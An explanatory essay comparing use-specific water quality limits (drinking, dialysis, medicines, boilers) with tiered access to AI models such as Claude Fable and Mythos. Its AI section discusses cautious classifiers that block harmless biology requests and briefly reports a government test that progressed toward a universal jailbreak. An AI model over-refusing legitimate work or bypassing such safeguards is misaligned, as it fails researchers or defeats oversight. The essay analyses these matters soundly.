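# Water quality limits by use as a model for tiered AI access, and why a limit on a capability depends on who is using it

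## Water grades and AI access tiers: the two systems compared

For many substances, the amount that water quality standards allow depends on what the water is for. *Drinking Water Regulations and Contaminants* lists the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s enforceable limit for fluoride in public drinking water as 4.0 milligrams per litre (mg/L). *AAMI & EPA Standards for Water Analysis* lists a limit of 0.2 mg/L for the water that clinics use in dialysis, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed.

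Some artificial intelligence (AI) developers now grade access to their systems in a similar way. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which the US company Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a beneficial purpose in those fields can apply for Mythos.

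### Limits on what water contains

To a water regulator, a contaminant is a substance in water whose amount there is reason to limit, whatever its source. Fluoride, for example, occurs naturally in groundwater, and many towns also add it on purpose. A contaminant's concentration is the amount in a given volume of water, usually in milligrams per litre. A contaminant limit is the highest concentration allowed in water for a stated use. The use matters because it is hard to judge whether a concentration is safe without knowing whether the water is for drinking, flushing toilets or dialysis, where only a thin membrane separates it from a patient's blood.

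Even within drinking water, one substance can have different levels set for different purposes. The US Department of Health and Human Services recommends 0.7 mg/L of fluoride for towns that add it, to prevent tooth decay while limiting damage to enamel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Development of Federal Recommendations and Regulations for Fluoride in Drinking Water*. EPA's figure of 4.0 mg/L, set in 1986, is the maximum allowed.

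The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guideline values for drinking water, which are not binding until a government adopts them. Its value for fluoride is 1.5 mg/L. Most countries have made that their national standard, though some with particular fluoride problems allow more, according to the Groundwater Project's *Regulations and Recommendations for Fluoride in Drinking Water*. In the United States, the enforceable limit for a substance in public drinking water is its maximum contaminant level (MCL), which is 4.0 mg/L for fluoride. States may also choose to enforce EPA's secondary standards, which are guidelines on taste, colour and cosmetic effects such as stained teeth. The secondary standard for fluoride is 2.0 mg/L. A community supplier whose water falls between 2.0 and 4.0 mg/L breaks no federal limit, but EPA requires it to notify the people it serves within twelve months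 of finding out.

The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) is a professional organisation whose committees include industry, care providers and regulators. It sets chemical and microbiological standards for dialysis water with the International Organization for Standardization, according to *Water Use in Dialysis* by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. AAMI's standards are voluntary, but its 2004 standard binds US clinics because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that regulates dialysis facilities, incorporated it into its regulations by reference. CMS's *Revisions to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix H* (2026) states that clinics may adopt newer and stricter versions as their own policy.

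Any of these figures can change. EPA is reassessing the health risks of fluoride and released the protocol for that work on 3 August 2026 (*Fluoride in Drinking Water*). The assessment will inform decisions about whether to revise the drinking-water standard, according to EPA's notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal.

Engineers call water fit for purpose when treatment has brought it to the quality its intended use needs. EPA's *Alternative Water Sources Research* defines fit-for-purpose specifications as the treatment that water from a particular source requires to reach a quality standard set "to ensure public health, environmental protection, or specific user needs". The specification therefore depends on the water's source as well as its use. Rainwater and sewage, for example, need very different amounts of treatment before they can be used to flush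 a toilet.

EPA's example is the headquarters of the San Francisco Public Utilities Commission, which treats blackwater (wastewater that includes toilet waste) in a constructed wetland and reuses it to flush the building's toilets. The commission could in principle bring that water up to drinking quality, but treatment beyond what the use requires wastes energy and chemicals, according to Columbia University's *The Basics*, an introduction to water reuse. Avoiding that waste is the main argument for having grades. A single strict standard would be simpler to write and enforce, but it would raise costs for people who only need water to flush a toilet.

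### Limits on what people can get from an AI model

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output in response to a request. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are a very long list of numbers. A model's capability is what it can do without safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse. A safeguard therefore changes what people can get out of a model but not its capability, which is how Fable and Mythos can be the same model.

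A classifier is a separate AI system that checks a model's requests or answers and blocks those it judges dangerous. A blocked request can still be answered by a weaker model. When Anthropic launched an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026, its classifiers passed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that this works as a safeguard because Opus 4.8 lacks the ability to complete the high-risk requests.

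Anthropic tuned these classifiers to be cautious and acknowledged that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. A classifier's safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests it blocks so that fewer harmful ones get through. In early data, more than 95 percent of sessions had no fallback to the weaker model. That average probably understates how often some users encountered fallback, because Anthropic had set most biology and chemistry requests to fall back. A biochemist would have run into the margin constantly, while a novelist rarely would have. This is the AI equivalent of overtreating water, and it affects the people with the most legitimate use for the capability.

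The margin has to be wide where knowledge is dual use, meaning useful both for legitimate work and for causing harm. Anthropic's example is a test of whether models could predict how a genetic change would affect shell assembly in adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. Its Mythos-class models did better than sophisticated models that specialise in proteins. This skill helps people design gene therapies, but Anthropic warns that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

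Developers try to estimate how much a model would add to what such a person could already do with other available tools, such as an internet search engine. This added help is called uplift. A model that recites a textbook gives very little uplift to somebody who owns the textbook, even if the material is alarming.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. Anthropic considers its Mythos-class models capable enough to present significant risks, and in April 2026 it released the first of them only to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure. That group had its own access tier, which is a set of permissions for users who meet stated conditions. Sorting users into tiers requires verifying who they are, what organisation they belong to and what work they do.

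AI access tiers can lift different safeguards for different users without ranking one group above another. Under Anthropic's plans in June, selected biology researchers would get the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cybersecurity safeguards still in place. Its security partners had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Water grades don't always form a single ranking either. Dialysis water has to be far cleaner than drinking water on most counts, but CMS notes that its selenium limit is looser because no selenium passes into the patient's blood at that level.

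Access tiers require the developer to control the computers that run the model, or at least the service through which requests reach it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (weights), run the model with or without a classifier in front of it, and retrain it to stop refusing. Publishing a model's weights therefore effectively puts everyone in the same tier.

### Capability, use and user

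Whether someone may use an AI system can depend on what the system can do, what they use it for, and who they are. Real rules usually combine these three factors, which makes the factors easy to confuse.

Suppose a developer decided never to release a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. That rule would depend only on the model's capability, so it would shut out both a hospital's security team and a ransomware gang. The developer could apply it by testing the model, without knowing anything about its customers.

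A rule against helping people break into networks they do not own forbids one use of a capable model while leaving the model available to everyone. The rule is hard to apply because a classifier has to work from the request, which is only a rough sign of the use. A question about how to exploit a flaw reads the same whether the sender wants to fix the flaw or attack through it. The request is an even weaker sign in distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, and which Fable 5's classifiers also cover. Each request in a distillation campaign may look ordinary, but Anthropic objects to what the sender does with a very large number of answers.

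Developers set rules about the user partly to get around that difficulty. A developer that cannot see how a capability will be used can still check who is asking for it. An employee of a known security firm probably wants access for security work, though their job falls well short of proving it. A vetted researcher can still misuse the access, or lose a password to someone who will.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos-class models involves capability, user identity and use. Anthropic restricted the models because of what they could do. A user's identity then determined whether they could have restrictions lifted, and their field of work, a broad description of use, determined which ones.

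Water rules can be divided in the same way, with the contents of the water in place of capability, though the match is loose because a contaminant does harm by itself and a capability needs somebody to apply it. AAMI set most of the dialysis limits that derive from EPA's list at a tenth of the drinking-water figure, and CMS reproduces its reasons. One reason is that dialysis uses far more water than drinking does, which is a fact about the use. Another is that the patients' kidneys excrete less of what gets into the blood, which is a fact about the person. Only people who need dialysis receive it, so the use already identifies the user and nobody has to verify the person. With AI, developers tend instead to infer a use they cannot observe from a user they can check.

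The two systems also differ in whether the user is the person harmed. Contaminated water harms the person who drinks it, so greater vulnerability is a reason to set stricter limits for dialysis patients than for the general public. When someone asks a model for attack code, the victim is usually someone else, and limits can be looser for vetted security researchers because they are more trustworthy.

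### Earlier comparisons with regulated industries

In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Bengüsu Özcan compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. Özcan found that in those four industries, government agencies commonly set the acceptable level of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its potential harm. Companies must show that their products are suitably safe, usually by testing for predefined conditions, and government or third-party inspectors check compliance at the start and repeatedly afterwards. AI relies mainly on companies governing themselves, and government oversight rests mostly on voluntary commitments. The conditions that AI companies watch for and their planned responses are loosely defined, and Özcan found no mandatory, continuous outside check on whether companies follow through.

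The launch of Fable 5 supports much of this. Anthropic itself decided that its models had become risky enough to need new safeguards, built the classifiers, chose how cautious to make them and brought in the outside testers. Governments had some part in the process. Anthropic consulted the US government in planning the expansion of access to Mythos 5, and in a brief test the UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing the safeguards across the board. Still, consulting a government is much less binding than having to comply with an MCL. Dialysis water suggests one route from voluntary limits to mandatory ones, since a committee of practitioners wrote its limits and a regulator later made them binding.

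No published work appears to develop a comparison between AI access tiers and grades of water, so the parallels here are an argument, not an established finding. The facts about water and about AI come from separate sources. Of Özcan's four industries, medicines probably come closest to the problem of tiers, because a prescription is a kind of verification. Water adds a case in which regulators have set several numerical limits for the same substance, each for a stated use, and then had to keep the different grades from mixing in the pipes.

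## How a drinking-water limit is calculated

Regulators calculate most chemical limits for drinking water from a dose that did no visible harm in a study. They divide that dose to allow for what the study could not show, then work out what concentration in water would keep people's intake below the result. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the numbers takes considerable expert judgement, and a different choice can raise or lower the limit tenfold.

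### Finding a tolerable dose

Many governments start from the method in WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022). WHO prefers studies of people to studies of animals, but for most substances few human studies exist. Researchers cannot ethically feed volunteers a suspected poison, and when pollution exposes people by accident, good records seldom exist of how much they took in or what else they took in with it. Most limits are therefore based on animal experiments. Researchers give groups of laboratory animals different daily doses, measured per kilogram of body weight, and look for damage. The highest dose at which they find none is the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL).

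Suppose four groups of rats get 0, 1, 10 and 100 mg/kg a day, and damage first appears at 10. The NOAEL is 1 mg/kg, even if the rats could have tolerated 7, because nobody tested 7. A study with few animals has a worse problem, because it can easily miss an uncommon effect. The NOAEL then comes out too high, so poor data can lead to a looser limit.

A newer method, the benchmark dose, largely fixes this. Statisticians fit a curve to the results at every dose, find the dose that would raise the rate of harm by a small amount, such as 5 or 10 percent, and use the lower end of the confidence interval around that dose. A small study has a wider interval, which starts at a lower dose, so weak data now make the limit stricter. WHO increasingly prefers this method where the data are good enough to fit the curve.

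Toxicologists then divide the dose by an uncertainty factor, which allows for what they do not know. The usual factor for an animal study is 100, which is 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, multiplied by 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. Toxicologists can add further factors if the studies were too short, if even the lowest dose tested did some harm, or if the harm is especially serious, such as fetal malformation. They can also use less than 10 where they know that humans are less sensitive than the species tested, or replace the standard tens with figures based on measurements of how the body handles the chemical.

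A large uncertainty factor reflects gaps in the evidence more than a high level of danger. WHO warns that it may set the limit well below the concentration at which anyone would fall ill, much as an AI classifier's safety margin covers requests that are probably harmless. Once the total factor reaches 1,000, WHO labels the limit provisional.

The result of this division is the tolerable daily intake (TDI), the amount of a substance, per kilogram of body weight, that a person can take in daily over a lifetime without appreciable risk. For food additives and pesticide residues, the term is "acceptable" daily intake, because people use those substances for a purpose. A contaminant usually serves no purpose in the water, so WHO chose "tolerable" to convey that its presence is merely permitted.

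Because the TDI covers a lifetime, a person can briefly exceed it without cause for concern if their longer-term average stays close to it and the excess is too small to cause immediate effects. The main exception is nitrate, whose limit protects bottle-fed infants from harm that comes on quickly.

### Turning the dose into a limit

WHO's formula for the limit is:

limit = TDI × body weight × share from water ÷ litres drunk per day

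Multiplying the TDI by body weight gives the amount of the substance one person can take in each day from all sources. The regulator allots a fraction of that amount, the share from water, to drinking water and leaves the rest for food, air and consumer products. Dividing the amount allotted to water by the litres drunk per day gives a concentration.

Suppose a hypothetical chemical has a no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL) of 1 mg/kg of body weight a day. Dividing that by an uncertainty factor of 100 gives a tolerable daily intake (TDI) of 0.01 mg/kg. WHO's default adult weighs 60 kg and so can take in 0.6 mg a day. If 20 percent of that, or 0.12 mg, may come from water, and the adult drinks the default 2 litres a day, the limit is 0.06 mg/L.

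WHO uses other defaults when children or bottle-fed infants are particularly vulnerable to a substance. The limits below for the invented chemical use the same TDI and 20 percent.

| Person the limit protects | Body weight | Water drunk per day | Limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | 60 kg | 2 L | 0.06 mg/L |
| Child | 10 kg | 1 L | 0.02 mg/L |
| Bottle-fed infant | 5 kg | 0.75 L | about 0.013 mg/L |

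The infant drinks less than half as much as the adult but weighs a twelfth as much, so it drinks 4.5 times as much water per kilogram of body weight. WHO generally rounds its values to one significant figure because it considers the inputs too rough to justify a second digit. Rounding would turn 0.013 into 0.01, a reduction of about a quarter.

These defaults come from the 2022 edition of the guidelines. WHO released a new edition in June 2026, according to Water Online's *WHO Unveils Third Addendum To Guidelines For Drinking-Water Quality* (2026). For chemicals, the summary of changes to WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* lists updated information on pesticides used to control disease-carrying insects and extra references on lead and toxic algae-like bacteria. It lists no change to the formula or the defaults, so they very probably still stand.

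The share from water depends less on biology than the other inputs do. Ideally, regulators would divide the TDI according to how much of a substance people get from food, water, air and products. When they lack that information, as they often do, WHO allots 20 percent to water. Where water is clearly the main source, as it is for some by-products of chlorination, the share can rise to 80 percent, which would raise the invented chemical's adult limit from 0.06 to 0.24 mg/L. WHO's default was 10 percent until it judged that figure excessively conservative. It is updating older values only as it reviews each chemical, so two equally toxic chemicals can have limits that differ by a factor of two because they were last reviewed at different times.

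Governments can also adjust the formula to local conditions. People who do manual labour in hot climates drink more, and WHO recognises that a country may need a lower fluoride limit to allow for this. For most other substances, WHO considers the adjustment unnecessary because water intake varies by a factor of perhaps two to four, which is small beside an uncertainty factor of 100. It takes a similar view of chloroform, which evaporates in the shower. Breathing it in roughly doubles a person's exposure, which is minor compared with the other uncertainties. The 0.06 mg/L limit is therefore not meant as a precise line between safe and dangerous water.

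### Chemicals that cause cancer

The TDI method works only if there is a dose below which a chemical does no harm. Toxicologists generally assume that no such dose exists for chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, since any exposure could in theory cause the mutation that starts a tumour. For these chemicals, WHO chooses a level of risk, one additional case of cancer for every 100,000 people who drink the water for 70 years, and calculates the concentration that corresponds to it.

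To find the concentration, modellers fit a curve to tumour rates in animals at high doses and extend it to lower doses, in effect as a straight line. Suppose the model's upper estimate for water containing 1 mg/L is one additional cancer per 100 people. On a straight line, a thousandth of the concentration carries a thousandth of the risk, so 0.001 mg/L corresponds to one additional cancer per 100,000 people and becomes the guideline value.

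Nobody can check the bottom of that line by experiment, because detecting one extra tumour in 100,000 animals would take at least several hundred thousand animals. The models also usually leave out how the body breaks down poisons and repairs its DNA. WHO therefore treats one in 100,000 as a plausible upper limit on the risk, and thinks the true figure is very likely lower and possibly close to zero.

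A government can divide WHO's value by ten if it prefers a risk of one in a million, or multiply it by ten if it will accept one in 10,000. Toxicologists cannot determine which is right, because that depends on how many cancers a country will tolerate in exchange for cheaper water. The TDI method involves a similar choice, but phrases like "without appreciable risk" make it harder to see.

Carcinogens that act without damaging DNA appear to have a safe dose, so WHO uses a tolerable daily intake (TDI) for them, usually with an additional uncertainty factor.

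### Microbes

Bacteria, viruses and parasites need yet another method. A chemical typically does harm over years of steady exposure, whereas one glass of water can carry enough microbes to make somebody ill, and they then multiply inside the body. Microbes also tend to clump or stick to particles, so their average concentration is a poor guide to how many are in any one glass. The effect of a dose depends on immunity too, so a dose that sickens a visitor may not affect a resident who has had the disease before.

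The microbial chapter of WHO's current *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* recommends quantitative microbial risk assessment. An assessor estimates how many organisms people swallow, then uses a dose-response model to turn that number into a probability of infection. Some of these models come from experiments in which healthy adult volunteers swallowed known numbers of microbes, so there is some doubt about how well they apply to babies or the very ill. The dose needed to infect someone varies widely between species. Fewer than ten *Campylobacter* bacteria can be enough, while the dangerous O157 strain of *E. coli* takes about 200.

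The next step is to convert infections into a burden of disease, which WHO measures in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. This unit puts mild and severe diseases on a single scale. Norovirus rarely causes symptoms for more than three days, so each case adds less to the burden than a case of rotavirus, which can put a child in hospital. WHO's target is at most a millionth of a DALY per person per year, or one healthy year lost annually in a city of a million people.

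This roughly matches the benchmark for cancer. One extra case per 100,000 people over 70 years is equivalent to one case a year among seven million people. If each case takes away about seven healthy years, the burden is a millionth of a DALY per person per year.

An assessor can work back from the disease burden to a tolerable concentration of microbes, but that concentration would be of little use as a legal limit. It is typically below one organism in 10,000 to 100,000 litres, and an adult drinking two litres a day would take nearly 14 years to drink 10,000 litres. No laboratory can routinely search that much water. Test results for microbes also tend to arrive after people have drunk the water.

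WHO therefore usually sets a target for the treatment works instead, measured in log reductions. Each log removes or kills nine-tenths of the remaining organisms, so three logs leave a thousandth of the original number. If a river has 10 organisms of some kind in each litre and the tolerable level is one per 100,000 litres, treatment has to cut the number by a factor of a million, which is six logs. A works might get three of those from filtration and three from ultraviolet light. Water from a cleaner river would need fewer logs to reach the same health target, so two towns with equally safe tap water can have different treatment requirements.

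Doing this for every microbe would be impractical, so assessors choose a few reference pathogens, generally at least one each from the bacteria, the viruses and the single-celled parasites. Treatment good enough for these should also deal with the rest. WHO's examples are *Campylobacter*, rotavirus and *Cryptosporidium*. *Cryptosporidium* is highly resistant to chlorine but vulnerable to ultraviolet light. Viruses are the hardest to filter out because they are so small, and some of them withstand ultraviolet light relatively well. A treatment plant that relied on a single process could therefore work very well against one group and let another through.

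### Why the legal limit can differ from the health goal

If laboratories cannot measure a contaminant at the concentration calculated to protect health, or treatment plants cannot reduce it to that level, WHO sets a provisional value at a higher concentration that they can manage. It leaves national governments to account for economic circumstances, so it expects some national standards to differ appreciably from its own values.

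US law keeps the two considerations apart by giving a contaminant both a health goal and an enforceable MCL. The goal, called the maximum contaminant level goal (MCLG), depends on health alone, and nobody has to meet it. The Safe Drinking Water Act requires EPA to set the MCL as close to the goal as is feasible with the best available treatment, taking cost into account. EPA may set a looser limit if the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify its costs. Feasibility includes measurement, since a supplier cannot show that it complies with a limit too low for its laboratory to measure.

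EPA's 2024 rule on PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) shows how far apart the health goal and the enforceable limit can be. PFAS are man-made chemicals whose very strong carbon–fluorine bonds keep them from breaking down. EPA set health goals of zero for the two best-known PFAS, PFOA and PFOS, because it considers both likely to cause cancer and knows of no safe dose. No supplier could prove that its water contains none, so EPA set the enforceable limit for each at 4.0 parts per trillion, a millionth of the limit for fluoride. It judged this to be about the lowest concentration that laboratories could reliably measure.

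The same rule covers four other PFAS. Three of them, PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA (better known as GenX), each have a limit of 10 parts per trillion (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). Laboratories can measure that concentration, and the limit for each of the three equals its goal.

The fourth, PFBS, has no limit of its own and counts only as part of a mixture. According to National Law Review, the mixture rule applies to water that contains at least two of the four. To calculate the mixture's hazard index, a chemist divides the concentration of each substance by the level considered safe for it and adds up the results. The total should not exceed 1. Water with 8 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 9 of PFNA meets both individual limits, but its index is 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7, so it fails. WHO recommends the same sum for a few groups of similar chemicals, including nitrate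 with nitrite. For most mixtures, it relies on the uncertainty factors to cover any combined effect.

Water utilities and industry challenged the PFAS limits in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., soon after EPA set them. In September 2025 EPA, by then under a new administration, asked the court to strike down the part of the rule that covers the four other PFAS, arguing that the agency had not followed the Act's requirements for public comment. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without a full hearing, and it heard oral arguments on 18 September, according to *PFAS in Drinking Water*, a tracker kept by Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program.

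Meanwhile, EPA proposed on 18 May 2026 to withdraw the limits for the three individual chemicals along with the mixture rule. A second proposal, which EPA (2026) announced in the Federal Register, would move the compliance date for PFOA and PFOS from 26 April 2029 to 26 April 2031 for suppliers that ask for more time. The limits for those two would stay at 4.0 parts per trillion, and suppliers with an extension would still have to test their water and report the results on the original schedule. Jones reported that neither proposal was final as of 21 November 2026 and that the whole 2024 rule was therefore still in force.

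The extension shows that cost can affect a rule's deadline as well as its limit. Suppliers have two more years to find the money and build the treatment, but the people they serve may drink water above the limit during that time. WHO is reviewing the evidence on 18 PFAS and plans to set its own values in 2027, according to its *Request for data on PFAS*.

### What the calculation takes for granted

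All of these methods require a dose that can be measured. Chemists can measure the milligrams of a substance in a litre of water, and researchers can estimate from surveys roughly how many litres people drink. Multiplying the two gives a dose that can be compared with the doses in a rat study. The dose is less certain for microbes, because assessors usually estimate the number in treated water from the number in the river and assume that the treatment performs as expected.

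The calculation also assumes that harm varies with the dose in a regular way. Otherwise, a result at 10 mg/kg could not be used to predict the effect of 1 mg/kg, and there would be no reason to divide by 100 or draw a straight line down to low doses. WHO prefers studies that clearly show this dose-response relation. Where the data are too thin for a formal value, it may offer only a rough reference figure, which it considers too uncertain to use in regulations.

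The calculation also assumes that the substance does not change in response to the limit. PFOA is as toxic under a limit of 4 parts per trillion as it would be under a limit of 40, and it cannot change its structure to get past a filter. A toxicity study done before the limit was set therefore remains valid afterwards. Microbes fit this assumption less well because they evolve, and WHO counts selective pressure among the reasons new pathogens appear.

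People can react to a rule by switching to a different chemical. Manufacturers under pressure to stop using PFOA turned to substitutes such as GenX. EPA could not use the toxicity studies on PFOA to set a limit for GenX, so it had to assess GenX separately and write another limit, which is one of those it now proposes to withdraw.

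## Different limits for different uses of water

Different uses of water need different limits, some of them on properties that drinking-water rules don't cover. The formula for a drinking-water limit assumes that a person drinks about two litres a day. Dialysis exposes a patient's blood to hundreds of litres a week across a membrane, without the gut as a barrier. Nobody drinks the water used in a factory or on a farm, where limits protect turbines, silicon wafers or people who eat irrigated lettuce.

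### Dialysis

A dialysis machine passes the patient's blood along one side of a thin membrane and a salt solution, which is mostly treated water, along the other. Waste diffuses out of the blood because the solution contains less of it. A contaminant that is more concentrated in the solution diffuses into the blood.

The table compares US drinking-water limits with the dialysis limits in *Preparation and quality management of fluids for haemodialysis and related therapies* (2024), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The drinking-water limits come from EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, except the one for aluminium, which is an EPA secondary standard.

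| Substance | Drinking water (mg/L) | Dialysis water (mg/L) | Drinking limit divided by dialysis limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aluminium | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.01 | 5 to 20 |
| Chloramine | 4.0 | 0.1 | 40 |
| Copper | 1.3 | 0.1 | 13 |
| Fluoride | 4.0 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Nitrate (as nitrogen) | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Selenium | 0.05 | 0.09 | about 0.6 |

The drinking-water figures differ in legal force. Those for fluoride, nitrate and selenium are enforceable limits (MCLs). The chloramine figure is the equivalent for disinfectants, which suppliers add to the water. Copper mostly comes from household plumbing, so EPA sets an action level, and a supplier has to take further steps if more than a tenth of its tap samples exceed it. The aluminium range is only a recommendation unless a state adopts it.

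Much of the gap between the two columns comes from volume. According to ISO, a patient's exposure can reach 500 litres a week or more, while healthy people seldom drink more than 12. CDC gives a weekly range of 300 to 600 litres for patients. If only volume mattered, each dialysis limit would be about a fortieth of the drinking-water limit, but among these six only chloramine's is.

The limit also depends on the body's defences. The gut absorbs between 0.04 and 1 percent of the aluminium a person swallows, and healthy kidneys excrete what gets through. Dialysis bypasses the gut, and the patient's kidneys no longer work. *Water content of aluminum, dialysis dementia, and osteomalacia* (1985) describes how aluminium then builds up in the tissues and causes dialysis encephalopathy, a brain disease.

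The rest of the difference comes from how committees chose the numbers. AAMI (2001) explains the reasoning behind an earlier US standard, which had the same limits for these six substances. Some of these substances had already harmed patients. Chloramine, which suppliers make from chlorine and ammonia, damages red blood cells. Copper had poisoned patients at concentrations below the drinking-water limit.

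The fluoride limit is more precautionary. At one clinic, 12 of 15 patients fell ill and three died after the equipment that removed dissolved salts became exhausted. The fluoride in their water reached as much as 22.5 mg/L, over a hundred times the dialysis limit. But AAMI questioned whether the concentration in fluoridated tap water, about 1 mg/L, would harm a patient at all.

AAMI had medical reasons for setting most trace element limits at a tenth of EPA's, but clinics could also reach that level with existing equipment. Reverse osmosis, which forces water through a very fine membrane, typically removes 90 to 99 percent of dissolved inorganic matter, so a clinic that uses it on legal tap water should meet the limits. The committee admitted that its assumptions were questionable but expected the resulting limits to cost clinics little. Like EPA's MCLs, these limits partly reflect what treatment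 can achieve.

Selenium was an exception because none of it passes into the blood at 0.09 mg/L. The same reasoning gave chromium a limit of 0.014 mg/L, well below the EPA's limit.

The looser selenium limit for dialysis seldom matters, because ISO assumes that clinics start with water that is already fit to drink. But it means water could meet every dialysis limit and still be illegal to supply to homes. EPA also limits many pesticides, while ISO sets no limits for them because routine measurement is difficult and expensive and little is known about their effects on dialysis patients.

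### Aluminium poisoning in Curaçao

In 1996, ten patients of a small dialysis centre on the Caribbean island of Curaçao died after treatment with tap water that contained aluminium. *Subacute aluminum intoxication in hemodialysis patients* (Berend, 2003) gives a detailed account. Berend was the centre's medical director, and a criminal case over the four years after the deaths examined whether its doctors had been negligent, so he was not a neutral observer. But tests of the water and the patients' blood support his explanation of the cause.

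Curaçao has no natural supply of fresh water, so it distilled its drinking water from the sea. The distilled water contained so little metal that the local hospital had used it for dialysis without further treatment for more than 26 years. A dialysis centre that opened in 1992 did the same. In May 1996 the water company replaced 2.2 kilometres of pipe to fix low pressure at the centre. The new iron pipe was lined with cement mortar to protect it from corrosion. Very pure water readily dissolves cement, this cement was unusually rich in aluminium, and the water took about two days to pass through the pipe.

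In June patients began to have nausea and vomiting. Their doctors found too much calcium in their blood, suspected the new pipe and closed the centre on 30 June. The patients seemed to improve. Then, days or weeks after their last session with the contaminated water, several had seizures and fell into comas. The cement had released aluminium as well as calcium. A water sample from 3 July contained 0.65 mg/L of aluminium, about 40 times the usual level and 65 times the dialysis limit.

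Of the 27 patients who had spent about 60 hours on dialysis with this water, ten died. Those who died weighed 57.5 kg on average, compared with 86.5 kg for the survivors, which fits toxicologists' practice of expressing a tolerable dose per kilogram of body weight. They were also older, so weight may not explain all of the difference in survival. The centre had planned to install a reverse osmosis unit that August.

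Healthy people could probably have drunk the same water without harm. It exceeded the European maximum for drinking water at the time, 0.2 mg/L, but limits at that level are based more on discoloured water and practical treatment than on poisoning. According to WHO's *Aluminium chemical fact sheet*, a limit based on health alone could be 0.9 mg/L. WHO did not adopt that figure because large treatment plants can reach 0.1 mg/L and small ones 0.2 mg/L. The health-based limit in the Government of Canada's *Aluminum in Drinking Water* (2021) is 2.9 mg/L.

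A person who drank 12 litres of the Curaçao water in a week would have swallowed 7.8 mg of aluminium and retained less than 0.1 mg. Dialysis with 300 litres a week, the low end of CDC's range, would have brought 195 mg to the membrane. Only part of that would have crossed into the blood, but it would have done so without passing through the gut.

In other places, suppliers added the aluminium deliberately. UK Kidney History's *Aluminium toxicity* describes how some water companies used large amounts of aluminium sulphate to clear cloudy water. This made the water more pleasant for households but more dangerous for people on dialysis at home. When Platts and colleagues studied 202 home dialysis patients in 1977, 11 had developed the brain disease and 21 had suffered spontaneous fractures.

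European governments responded in 1986 by asking drinking-water companies to warn the health authorities if aluminium rose above 0.03 mg/L, a level of no concern to anyone who only drinks the water. But a check at the treatment works would not have helped in Curaçao, because the aluminium entered the water after it left the works.

### Water for medicines

The United States Pharmacopeia (USP) publishes quality standards for medicines and their ingredients, including water. Its two main grades of water for making medicines are Purified Water and Water for Injection, and it has a separate standard for dialysis water. USP's *Water for Hemodialysis Applications* warns that water can meet EPA's rules and still seriously harm dialysis patients.

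Manufacturers use Purified Water in products such as syrups and skin creams. The standard for this water limits its conductivity, which rises with the amount of dissolved salt, and its total organic carbon, which indicates contamination by almost any organic substance. Manufacturers start with drinking water, which is already subject to limits on many individual poisons, and use the two general measurements to check whether purification has worked.

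Water for Injection has to meet both of those limits and a third, for endotoxins. These are fragments of the outer walls of certain bacteria, and they cause fever when they reach the blood. Heat can kill the bacteria and a filter can remove them, but both can leave the fragments behind, so sterile water can still be unfit to inject. Drinking-water rules have no endotoxin limit because the gut is a good barrier to endotoxins.

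The limit for Water for Injection is 0.25 endotoxin units per millilitre, the same as ISO's limit for ordinary dialysis water. The limit that US dialysis clinics must meet is eight times higher, at 2 units. In ordinary dialysis the membrane offers some protection, though AAMI found that at least some modern membranes let endotoxins through.

Some related treatments put the fluid straight into the bloodstream, 20 to 70 litres at a time. A 10-millilitre injection at the limit of 0.25 endotoxin units per millilitre would carry 2.5 units, but 20 litres would carry 5,000. Clinics that offer these treatments, particularly in Europe, therefore aim for fluid with less than 0.03 units per millilitre. AAMI's committee considered requiring this in 2000 but could not agree. Some members thought filters at the point of use would be enough.

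### Water for boilers and silicon chips

Industrial limits protect equipment and products. In a boiler, the main concerns are hardness, dissolved oxygen and silica. Hard water contains calcium and magnesium, which form scale on the hot metal. Scale conducts heat poorly, so the metal underneath can overheat and burst. Dissolved oxygen corrodes steel and leaves pits in it. Silica can leave the boiler with the steam and settle as a glassy deposit on turbine blades.

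These problems become worse as pressure rises, so a power station needs much purer water than a laundry. Engineers often remove the last traces of oxygen with a chemical such as hydrazine, which is toxic. The treated water may then contain far less calcium and oxygen than tap water and still be unsafe to drink. Tap water's hardness and oxygen make it unsuitable for a power station's boilers but don't harm the people who drink it.

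Chip factories rinse silicon wafers many times, and anything in the water can stay behind when a wafer dries. A particle can block or bridge a circuit thousands of times thinner than a hair, and metal atoms can change how the silicon conducts. So the factories limit particles, metals, silica, organic carbon and bacteria in the water, often to parts per billion or less.

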